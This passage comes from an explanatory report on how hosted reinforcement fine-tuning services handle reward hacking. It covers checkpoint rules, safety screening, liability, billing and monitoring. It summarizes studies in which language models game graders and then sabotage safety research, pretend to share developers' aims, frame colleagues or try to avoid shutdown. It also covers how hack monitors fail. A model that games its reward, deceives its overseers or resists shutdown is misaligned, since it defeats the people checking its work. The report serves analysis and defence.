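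The automatic evaluations on Foundry and OpenAI's service aren't independent, because they use the training grader. Microsoft says the results should improve during the job if the model is learning, but they would also improve if the model were learning to fool the grader. Customers can still get an independent evaluation by having an expert review the saved responses.

### Whether Google's service can use a different metric

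Google comes closest to offering a built-in independent evaluation. Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* explains how to have its Gen AI evaluation service score each checkpoint automatically. The customer defines the metrics and can give each one its own judge prompt, so the metrics can differ from the reward. The feature is in preview and available in one US region.

It is less clear whether RFT customers can use it. The example on that page uses supervised fine-tuning data. The October 28, 2026 version of Google Cloud's technical reference lists an `evaluationConfig` field for supervised jobs but not for reinforcement jobs. Google's *Class CreateTuningJobConfig*, part of its Java library documentation, includes the same option but names only supervised tuning, preference tuning and distillation as training methods.

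On the other hand, Google Cloud's RFT overview explains how Google charges customers who configure the evaluation service to run automatically during tuning. That implies RFT customers can configure this, unless Google copied the paragraph from a more general page. The technical reference is probably more reliable because it defines the fields a job request can contain. So as of late October, the evaluation service could use a metric different from the reward, but an RFT job probably couldn't start it automatically.

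Customers can do much the same themselves. Google's reference includes an endpoint for each saved checkpoint, so a script can send new prompts to several checkpoints and score the responses with any metric or pass them to a reviewer.

Google's sample metric, "FLUENCY", would be a poor test for reward hacking. Its judge prompt is "Evaluate this" followed by the response, and includes neither the question nor a reference answer. The friendly but false promise of a refund in the earlier example about a shop's returns policy would probably score well. An evaluation has to measure what the customer wants, and using a different metric from the reward doesn't guarantee that.

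### Which checkpoint each service favors

The next table shows an invented run that ends with the same scores as run A. The grader's score rises throughout, but the expert's peaks at step 20.

| Step | Validation reward | Expert's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

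The services' rules would all steer the customer toward the later checkpoints:

| Service | Documented rule | Effect on this run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward | Deletes step 20 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Offers the most recent checkpoint if the job pauses at $5,000 | Offers the most heavily hacked model so far |
| Amazon Bedrock | Stops training when validation metrics level off | Continues well past step 20 |
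| Google | Deploys the last checkpoint unless the customer chooses another | Deploys step 60 |

OpenAI saves a full checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest validation reward. This is a sensible defense against overfitting, because validation reward falls when a model overfits and the best checkpoints come from before the fall. If the model is hacking the grader, however, the same rule favors checkpoints that exploit the grader. Here it would keep steps 40, 50 and 60, or steps 30, 40 and 50 if OpenAI counts the final model separately.

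The customer could still learn from the saved validation responses that step 20 was best, but would no longer have that model. Pausing the job at step 20 would have saved a usable copy. If the validation set is small, an earlier checkpoint could also be saved by luck. With only 20 responses per run, as in OpenAI's sample job, the order of scores such as 0.74 and 0.79 is largely due to chance.

Bedrock's early stopping could prevent reward hacking by accident, if real improvement levels off and the job ends before the model finds an exploit. Otherwise, the job may stop only when nearly every response uses the exploit and the reward can't rise much further. If the customer skips the optional validation set, early stopping also has no held-out scores to monitor.

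AWS's advice on how long to train has the same weakness. In the best-practices post that HKU SPACE republished, AWS says models trained on small datasets often keep improving for 6 to 12 epochs (passes over the data), while larger datasets may need only 3 to 6. It recommends monitoring validation metrics to prevent overfitting. If the grader is flawed, part of the improvement could be reward hacking, which extra epochs would make worse.

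Google's default gives the worst result in this run, but it may be the easiest to change. Google's checkpoint guide explains how to test each saved checkpoint and make a different one the default. The guide covers Gemini tuning in general and its examples use supervised tuning, but RFT jobs have their own checkpoint settings.

Google's RFT customers should set the checkpoint interval themselves, because a job otherwise saves one checkpoint per epoch, according to Google Cloud. With 10,000 prompts and 32 prompts per step, the checkpoints would be about 313 steps apart, so the first might come long after reward hacking began. The sample job in the quickstart saves a checkpoint every five steps.

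The reference also gives a formula for the total number of steps, but it must be wrong. It multiplies epochs by samples per prompt and divides by the number of prompts in the dataset, so a job with 15 epochs, 16 samples per prompt and 1,000 prompts would have 0.24 steps. The usual calculation, epochs times prompts divided by batch size, gives about 469 steps for a batch size of 32.

The default checkpoint also matters if the customer later continues training with a better grader, because Google starts the new job from it unless the customer names another. In this run, the new job would start from step 60, after the model had learned the hack.

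Microsoft's main guide doesn't explain which checkpoint becomes the final model when a job finishes normally. Microsoft's automatic evaluations would show improvement throughout this run.

A better approach is to choose the checkpoint by an independent score. The customer doesn't need to evaluate every checkpoint. Testing the base model, one checkpoint from the middle of the run and the last one would reveal the decline here. The customer should then test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts, because the highest of several scores is likely to be a little too high.

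### Evidence from training on rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how these problems occur in real training runs. It studies open-weight models that learned to answer medical and science questions. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models.

Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions that the drug can cause drowsiness". A judge model, which the study calls a verifier, checked whether a response met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This grading method is a more detailed version of the model graders that all four hosted services support.

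The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four main runs, one for each combination of subject and verifier. The weaker verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI also allowed as a judge in its RFT service. The stronger was GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses using the same rubrics. The panel's scores had no effect on training.

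To measure verifier failure, they looked at criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the one before:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Training verifier | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
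| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. The researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger models got better scores from the panel but exploited the weak verifier at a similar rate.

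The exploitation rate can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the verifier more, because as the model runs out of real improvements to make, the verifier's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. Stronger evidence comes from HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and roughly held that level.

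These results are relevant to the services' checkpoint rules. In every main run, the training verifier's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it, so a customer who kept the highest-scoring checkpoints or deployed the last one would have chosen a late model each time. That would have been a reasonable choice with GPT-OSS-120B, but the panel's score for GPT-4o-mini had already peaked around the middle of training.

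Choosing a late checkpoint lowered scores modestly by these measures. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, choosing by training reward lowered the panel's score by 0.45% to 1.81%, depending on the size of the model. On HealthBench, the final score was about 5% below the peak but still above the base model's.

### How the verifiers failed

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 criteria that the verifier wrongly credited. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. For example, the verifier might accept a response that only recommended calling a doctor when the criterion also required advice to stop taking a drug. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the response had left unstated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim.

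GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both verifiers already had instructions to reject a response unless it met every part of a criterion, so repeating that rule in a judge's prompt may not help much. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones is more promising, because the judge then has fewer chances to overlook a missing part.

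The study also proposes the self-internalization gap, a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. The researchers put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the same model was to produce those responses without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. Its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs, and its best point was within 100 steps of the panel's.

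Customers of hosted services may not be able to calculate this gap, since it requires the model's probabilities for a supplied text. The gap also measures progress toward satisfying the rubric, so it won't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A better verifier solved only part of the problem. For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers asked the panel models to compare the trained model's responses with the base model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not.

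On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall score fell by 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics, where about 90% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore gain more by adding material than by checking it, and the average response became 2.8 times as long. The researchers didn't test this explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

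The comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the loss, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A customer who cares more about completeness might disagree with some of those verdicts, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

For a customer, the result means that a second judge isn't fully independent if it uses the same rubric as the first. Each kind of evaluation has a different blind spot:

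| Who scores responses to new prompts | What this can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader | Memorization | Hacks that work on every prompt |
| A stronger judge with the same rubric | Errors in applying the rubric | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| A strong judge without the rubric | Omissions from the rubric | Mistakes that language models share |
| Experts | Mistakes that language models share | Rare failures, if they read few responses |

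### Models as the reference

The panel is a weaker reference than readers might expect from its members' names. The researchers compared several judges with human experts who had marked responses against rubrics. The comparison used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights performance on passes and failures equally.

| Judge | Agreement with the panel, medical / science | Macro-F1 against experts, medical / science |
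|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 76.3 / 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 80.2 / 80.1 |
| Panel members | 95.3–97.2% / 95.8–96.9% | 79.7–80.9 / 79.4–81.3 |

Each panel member's agreement is measured against the majority of the other two. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' judgments about as well as the panel members did, so the panel may sometimes have been wrong to reject a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had credited. Part of the 15–28% exploitation rate could therefore be panel error. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates conservative because all three panel models had to reject a criterion. But the three models' high agreement with each other suggests they might make the same mistakes, which would make this requirement a weaker safeguard. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is more convincing because that verifier also matched the experts least closely.

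The experts had marked responses from older GPT-4 models, not from the models in the study. A judge that grades ordinary responses well may do worse on responses from a model trained against a similar judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment in which this seems to have happened. Training against reasoning models as judges produced outputs that also received undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge the researchers used as a reference. These outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

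Researchers can avoid relying on a reference judge by deliberately adding biases to the training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test system that does this, so the researchers know which weakness a model could exploit. It also introduces an automated tool that looks for hacking in the model's responses. Customers can't use the same approach to evaluate a real job because they don't know their grader's flaws in advance.

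Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. They also used models to score the trained models' responses, so their results don't show how doctors or scientists would have rated them. A customer can get expert ratings for a single model with fairly little work, since an expert spending five minutes per response could review 100 responses in a little over eight hours.

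## What the services check and what they leave to the customer

OpenAI and Microsoft test a tuned model for harmful content, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm, before they let the customer deploy it. None of the four companies documents its own test of how well the model does the customer's task, so a model that has learned to get high scores from its grader without doing the task well can pass the provider's checks and be deployed.

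### Screening for harmful content

According to the June 2026 version of its RFT guide, OpenAI first screens the training and validation files automatically. It does this when the customer starts a job, not when the customer uploads them. The customer can then reuse a file that passed without waiting for it to be screened again.

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including threats, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of examples.

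Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (2025) describes a similar process with four categories: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. Microsoft checks the data before training, then simulates a conversation with the tuned model. Customers can't change the thresholds. They learn which categories failed, but Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable, so customers probably can't read the responses that caused the failure.

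That page names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but not the two models that Foundry trains with RFT. Microsoft seems to test those two as well. Muralidharan wrote in August 2025 that pausing a job produces a checkpoint that customers can deploy after a safety evaluation, and Microsoft had first released the pause feature for reasoning models.

AWS documents much less for Bedrock. Its launch post, *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, mentions automatic validation of the training data, but in a passage about file formats, so this is probably a format check. The only content check in AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* flags material that may conflict with Anthropic's license terms, but Anthropic makes none of the three models that Bedrock customers can train with RFT. AWS's guide to RFT jobs for Nova models goes straight from training to deployment without describing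 a safety test.

Google Cloud mentions neither data screening nor a safety test in the August 2026 version of its RFT overview. Google covers datasets and several other topics on separate pages and may describe such checks there.

### Why a hacked model can pass

Reward hacking is failure at a task the customer defined, and the providers' tests don't measure that task. Neither the padded aspirin answer from OpenAI's patient-case experiment nor the false promise of a refund in the shop returns example is hateful, violent or sexual. OpenAI has a category for advice that violates its policies, but it would be an unreliable test for padding because a medical model gives advice whether or not it is hacking.

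A provider can't easily add the missing test. It has the customer's prompts, reference answers and grader, but these may not fully express what the customer wants. If the provider used the customer's grader for the test, a model that had learned to exploit that grader would score very well.

The safety tests can catch a hack when the exploit is harmful content. Suppose a company trains a model to write payment reminders, and its judge gives higher scores to letters that sound more urgent. The model might learn to threaten people. A test of the finished model might catch this, but screening the data wouldn't prevent it, because an RFT dataset contains prompts and reference answers, not the responses the model will learn to write.

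Even then, the provider's advice could lead the customer to the wrong cause. In its sample error message, Microsoft tells customers to review their training data and resubmit the job. OpenAI suggests using its rules for model behavior to find "areas for additional training data". In the payment-reminder example, the data is fine and the customer needs to fix the judge's instructions.

Screening can also block legitimate work. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question posted to Microsoft's support forum, describes a fine-tuning job that Azure rejected because the data contained violent material. The job was to train a classifier, and Ayala wrote that it needed those examples. Ayala's organization already had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but Microsoft's training thresholds are separate from them. Azure can therefore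 reject a well-designed job because of its subject, and a badly designed job can pass if its subject is harmless, such as refunds.

Microsoft also filters prompts and responses after deployment. By default, the filters cover the same kinds of harmful content, along with protected material and attempts to hijack the model through its prompt. They would let a false but polite answer through for the same reason the earlier tests would.

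### Who answers for a bad grader

AWS's Responsible AI Policy, last updated on January 13, 2025, makes customers and their end users responsible for every decision, action, piece of advice or failure to act that results from their use of the AI services. The policy doesn't mention reward functions, but this clause is broad enough to cover wrong decisions by a model that learned to exploit its reward function.

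AWS also tells customers in the policy that they should evaluate outputs for accuracy. For consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis, hiring or lending, customers must assess the risks and put in place "appropriate human oversight, testing, and other use case-specific safeguards". They also agree to give AWS information about their compliance on request.

Customers in these fields have good reason to keep a record of expert reviews. AWS doesn't define "testing", so a lender might argue that a high validation reward is enough, but that argument would be weak if the grader was flawed, and a record of expert reviews would be much better evidence.

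In its launch post for Bedrock, however, AWS advertises that RFT improves accuracy by 66% on average over base models, without explaining which tasks it used or how it measured accuracy. The policy does not assure customers that their own models will improve.

Three clauses in the May 2026 version of the service terms are also relevant. In the first, AWS writes that its AI services aren't intended for critical systems that could cause serious injury, or for clinical decisions without other support. Customers who use them in these ways are "responsible for liability that may arise in connection with any such uses". A hospital that repeated OpenAI's patient-case experiment on Bedrock and let the model make diagnoses alone would bear that liability.

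Another clause limits AWS's promise to defend customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims. The promise doesn't apply if a customer has fine-tuned the model and the infringement "would not have occurred but for this fine-tuning". If a grader rewarded similarity to passages from a textbook, for example, the model might learn to reproduce them, and the customer would have to deal with the publisher's claim without AWS's help. Some RFT customers may not have this protection at all, because AWS's list of covered services doesn't include gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3 32B. It includes Nova Lite but doesn't mention Nova 2 Lite separately.

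Under the remaining clause, AWS won't access or use a customized model "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Amazon Bedrock Service" or to comply with the law. Many customers will want this privacy, but it means they shouldn't expect AWS to read a model's answers and warn them about reward hacking.

AWS says on a page about its first-generation Nova models that building measures for safety, security and trust is "a shared responsibility between AWS and our customers". The policy and the service terms put nearly all of the responsibility for the quality of a tuned model's answers on the customer.

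OpenAI, Microsoft and Google set their legal terms in agreements separate from their RFT guides. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their use. In general guidance for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft recommends that customers keep measuring harms and add new metrics as they discover new problems. These recommendations don't determine who is liable. Before a customer of these services trains a model for consequential decisions, a lawyer should check the agreement for the points AWS covers: required testing, liability for the model's decisions, the effect of fine-tuning on any indemnity, and the provider's right to inspect the model.

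### Who pays for a failed run

A run can fail because the provider's system crashes, the model produces harmful content, or the model learns to exploit the grader. Providers cover some of the cost of the first two kinds of failure, but none of the four mentions a refund for reward hacking in its documentation.

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, in a version from August 2026, lists a price of $100 per hour for training o4-mini, plus the cost of any tokens a judge model uses. OpenAI doesn't charge for queues, safety checks or work lost through its own errors. In one example, a job crashes after three hours of training, an hour after saving its last checkpoint. The customer keeps that checkpoint and pays $200 for the two hours that produced it.

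OpenAI charges for every successful update to the model, including updates that teach it to hack the reward. It also doesn't refund unused prepaid API credits.

The tenth step of OpenAI's sample job took 732 seconds. If all 20 steps took that long, training would cost about $406, excluding judge tokens. If an early warning led the customer to notice a hack and cancel at step 10, they would save half of that.

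Hourly billing also encourages customers to use weaker judges, because slower grading costs more. OpenAI says a reasoning model may take ten times as long to grade as a non-reasoning one, and it advises customers to choose the smallest judge that meets their quality requirements. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, models learned to exploit the weaker verifier much more than the stronger one. A customer who wants to save money on the judge should first test whether the cheaper model gives high scores to padded or evasive answers.

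OpenAI gives similar advice about validation, which costs extra but can reveal problems earlier. In the sample job, validation took 102 seconds of the tenth step, which would cost only about $2.80 for 20 new responses to read.

OpenAI's billing guide doesn't state whether customers pay for a model that OpenAI's safety tests block. According to Microsoft's 2025 page, customers aren't charged for training if the data or the finished model fails its safety checks. If the same rule applies to reinforcement fine-tuning, a shop using Foundry wouldn't pay for training a model that fails the checks because it threatens people, but would pay full price for one that passes them and promises refunds the shop doesn't give.

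Microsoft automatically pauses an RFT job when training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job, but Microsoft does not limit the cost of a resumed job. In its guide to managing costs, Microsoft confirms that Azure OpenAI has no hard spending limit, although OpenAI offers one on its own platform. Azure customers can set budget alerts, but cost records may arrive late, and making an alert trigger an automatic response takes custom development. Customers can also pause a job manually any time after its first step, which stops the charges and saves a checkpoint.

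The automatic pause protects the customer's budget better than it protects the model. At OpenAI's hourly rate, $5,000 would pay for about 246 steps of the sample job. In the small GSM8K experiment, most of the damage in the format-only run occurred within 20 steps.

Customers who deploy a checkpoint to test it should remove the deployment afterward, because Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting a fine-tuned model, even if nobody uses it.

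Bedrock customers have less freedom to check a model during training, because they can't pause a job halfway, have an expert test the model and then continue. AWS's *Stop a model customization job*, which covers all kinds of customization, warns that customers can't resume a stopped job. They pay for the work already done, and Bedrock doesn't create a model from it. The closest substitute is a short separate run. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* pricing page listed a rate of $80 per training hour for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, so two hours of training would cost $160.

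Google charges for the tokens generated during each job's training phase, and using a tuned model costs 1.5 times as much per token as using its base model. If padding made a Gemini model's answers 2.8 times as long, as in one of the rubric experiments, each answer would cost about 4.2 times as much in output tokens as the base model's. The customer would pay the difference for as long as they used the model.

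| Service | Charge for training | If the customer stops the job | If the model fails a safety test | If the model has hacked the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 per hour for o4-mini, plus judge tokens | Pays for work done; pausing saves a checkpoint | No refund mentioned in the billing guide | No refund documented |
| Microsoft Foundry | Per token or per hour, depending on the model | Pausing stops charges and saves a checkpoint | No charge, according to the 2025 page on other models | No refund documented |
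| Amazon Bedrock | $80 per hour for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B | Pays for work done; gets no model and can't resume | No such test documented | No refund documented |
| Google | Per token in the training phase | Not covered in the overview | Not covered in the overview | No refund documented |

Providers have good reason not to refund every disappointing model. The customer wrote the grader, and a provider would have trouble telling a genuine complaint from an attempt to get free training. But this leaves the customer with the full cost of a hidden flaw in the grader, including a second run to fix it.

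### Who does what

The last table shows who is responsible for the quality of the model's work, excluding content safety. For each task, it shows whether the provider does it, supplies a tool for it, advises the customer to do it, or doesn't appear to document it in its RFT guidance. Some providers both supply a tool and give advice.

No provider does any of these jobs itself. Monitoring comes closest, because all four services chart the rewards automatically, but the customer still has to interpret the charts. Google also deploys the last checkpoint to an endpoint automatically, but the customer must decide whether to use it.

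Most of the tools help with the early stages of a job. Only Google supplies a tool for independent evaluation, an evaluation service that is still in preview. The RFT guidance includes no tools or advice for monitoring after release, although a grader's flaws may become visible only then. If the shop in the earlier example extended its refund period to 60 days, a model trained on the old policy would start giving wrong answers that no content filter would block.

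| Responsibility | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader design | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool |
| Grader testing | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool | Advises it | Supplies a tool |
| Monitoring the run | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool |
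| Response inspection | Advises it; supplied a tool (Evals) that was due to close on November 30 | Supplies a tool and advises | Supplies a tool for use after training | Not documented |
| Independent evaluation | Advises it | Not documented | Advises it; requires testing for consequential decisions | Supplies a tool (preview) |
| Release decision | Advises it | Not documented | Advises it | Supplies a tool for choosing a checkpoint |
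| Monitoring after release | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

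## A stronger division of responsibility

AWS, Microsoft and Google already publish models that divide duties between a cloud provider and its customers. These deal mostly with security, and none mentions graders or rewards, but they are a useful starting point because they assign specific jobs to each side instead of just telling customers to be careful.

### The existing models

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and customers responsible for security "in" the cloud. The two divide some tasks, such as patching, where AWS handles its infrastructure and customers handle their own operating systems and applications.

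AWS's *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock* applies the shared responsibility model to Bedrock in a single sentence about configuration and IT controls. That sentence would cover a Lambda grader with the wrong permissions, but probably not one that rewards padded answers.

Microsoft divides responsibility for AI into separate layers for the platform, the application and how people use it. It lists tuning under the platform layer, along with model safety and the governance of training data. Its explanation of that layer covers filters for harmful inputs and outputs, but not what a customer's training rewards.

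Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* comes closest to covering training objectives. Microsoft writes that for platform services such as Azure AI, it "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration". But it also writes that these customers "own" the design and implementation of their models, including fine-tuning. A Foundry customer can't tell from the overview which part of tuning Microsoft shares responsibility for.

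Google Cloud argues that shared responsibility "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes". It points out that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration and that customers struggle to keep up with each service's settings. Under its alternative, "shared fate", Google supplies secure defaults, tested templates and firm recommendations. Google also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, which offer customers cyber insurance.

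A flawed grader resembles a misconfigured server because in both cases the customer makes a mistake on a system the provider understands better. But Google hasn't extended shared fate to training objectives. The September 3, 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility* covers infrastructure, access, software updates, security incidents and legal compliance.

| Model | Provider's part | Customer's part | Covers training objectives? |
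|---|---|---|---|
| AWS shared responsibility | Infrastructure and the services that run on it | Data, access, applications and settings | No |
| Microsoft shared responsibility for AI | Platform and its safety systems; a share of tuning | Use, governance and fine-tuning | Only through the word "tuning" |
| Google shared fate | Secure platform, defaults, templates and access to insurance | Data, access policies and legal requirements | No |

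European law doesn't fill the gap either. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a higher threshold for models with systemic risk.

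An RFT job is very unlikely to reach that level. Training Qwen3 32B for 20 steps, with 512 responses per step and 3,400 tokens per response, takes roughly 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of thumb, less than a three-thousandth of the lower threshold. The test is also a poor guide to reward hacking, because it measures the size of the modification, and even a very short run can do serious damage.

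### What a provider is better placed to see

The provider's systems handle every response and every score, while some customers see only a small validation sample. With a closed model, only the provider can measure the model's internal activity.

A provider also hosts many jobs. Suppose a grader flaw leads to hacking in one out of every 200 jobs. A customer who runs five jobs has about a 2.5% chance of encountering it, while a provider that hosts 2,000 jobs should expect ten cases. If the provider recorded the first few, it could warn later customers.

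The customer should still decide what counts as a good answer, because they know the task best. But the provider is better placed to check for flaws that recur across tasks, and to look for changes in the model that the customer wouldn't think to test.

### Hacks that spread beyond the task

Such changes are a concern because a model that learns to hack one grader may behave differently elsewhere. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through extra training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks from Anthropic's production training.

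The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from cheating to other harmful behavior emergent misalignment.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) used milder examples. It fine-tuned models on over a thousand sample conversations in which an assistant exploited a stated grading method. In one such task, the grader scores a thank-you note by counting phrases such as "grateful". The tuned models also exploited graders in new tasks. The tuned GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, but not every model became misaligned in these ways.

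Neither design closely matches a typical customer job. Anthropic's researchers deliberately taught their model about the exploits. Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their models imitated finished hacks instead of discovering them through rewards. Those hacks, however, are closer to the ones a customer might see in a writing task.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested emergent misalignment at about the scale of a small customer job. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems for 24 steps. The prompt described the available hacks, and an honest solution would fail because the tests contained wrong answers. By the end, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time.

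Misalignment rose when the model began to hack and didn't rise in runs where it never learned to. Models trained without the loopholes also scored lower on misalignment. The evaluations covered blackmail, framing a colleague and a range of simulated conversations. This suggests that even a small job can lead from hacking to broader misalignment, though few customers would both describe the hacks to the model and make honest success impossible, as this experiment did.

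*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports less consistent results. The researchers trained four open models on programming-contest problems with known loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most settings.

In the runs singled out as most egregious from that group, average misalignment across the tests was only 4.0% to 6.4%. It reached 12.8% in a run where the model had learned about hacks from documents, mostly because that model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. Some models also drifted toward misalignment before they learned to hack, or without hacking at all.

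Another 2026 project trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide variety of exploitable coding tasks without giving the models any hints. Both learned to hack and did so on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero. The one exception was a test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

There is stronger evidence that hacking spreads to similar tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a model Bedrock also offers for RFT, on exploitable coding tasks. On new problems where only cheating could pass the tests, its rate of hacking rose from 3% to 38%. Versions previously trained never to game an evaluation also learned to hack, and continuing to reward that rule during the run didn't reduce the hacking.

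A customer can also introduce hacking before RFT begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a small program. The models could also edit the test that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly.

The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 sample solutions from o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that cheated. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated in 96% of trials. Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. AWS advises customers to start with supervised fine-tuning when rewards are zero. Customers who do this should therefore filter their examples with a stricter check than the grader.

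These studies justify checking for wider misbehavior after RFT, especially in coding and agent jobs. They provide much less evidence about models that learn to pad text. The provider is best suited to run the check, because a company that trains a model to answer questions about refunds is unlikely to test whether the model would frame a colleague.

The safety tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run might miss misalignment that appears only on certain prompts, and a pass could give the customer false confidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, all contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, but when the question mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

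A similar pattern appeared when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a dataset in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard prompts, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. These models were trained to imitate harmful examples, not against a grader, so the rates may not carry over to RFT, but prompt format probably matters there too. Providers should run some of their safety tests in the format of the customer's training prompts, which they already have.

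### The cost of correcting hacks during training

A more ambitious provider could look for hacks during training and stop the model from learning them. A benchmark from late 2025 compared several ways of doing this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole in the test. Without intervention, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps and eventually exploited it in 79% of trials.

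When a monitor flagged a hack, the researchers either subtracted a penalty from the reward or left the response out of the update. They tested both methods with monitors of varying accuracy and ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With flagged responses left out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one of three runs |
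| Judge model | Limited hacking, but the model learned to code less well | Hacking took over in two of three runs, and the model also learned to code less well |

Models trained with a perfect monitor programmed slightly better than models trained without the loophole. Less accurate monitors hurt performance because they also penalized or removed legitimate responses. The judge model caught most of the hacks, but it flagged so many legitimate responses that its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%.

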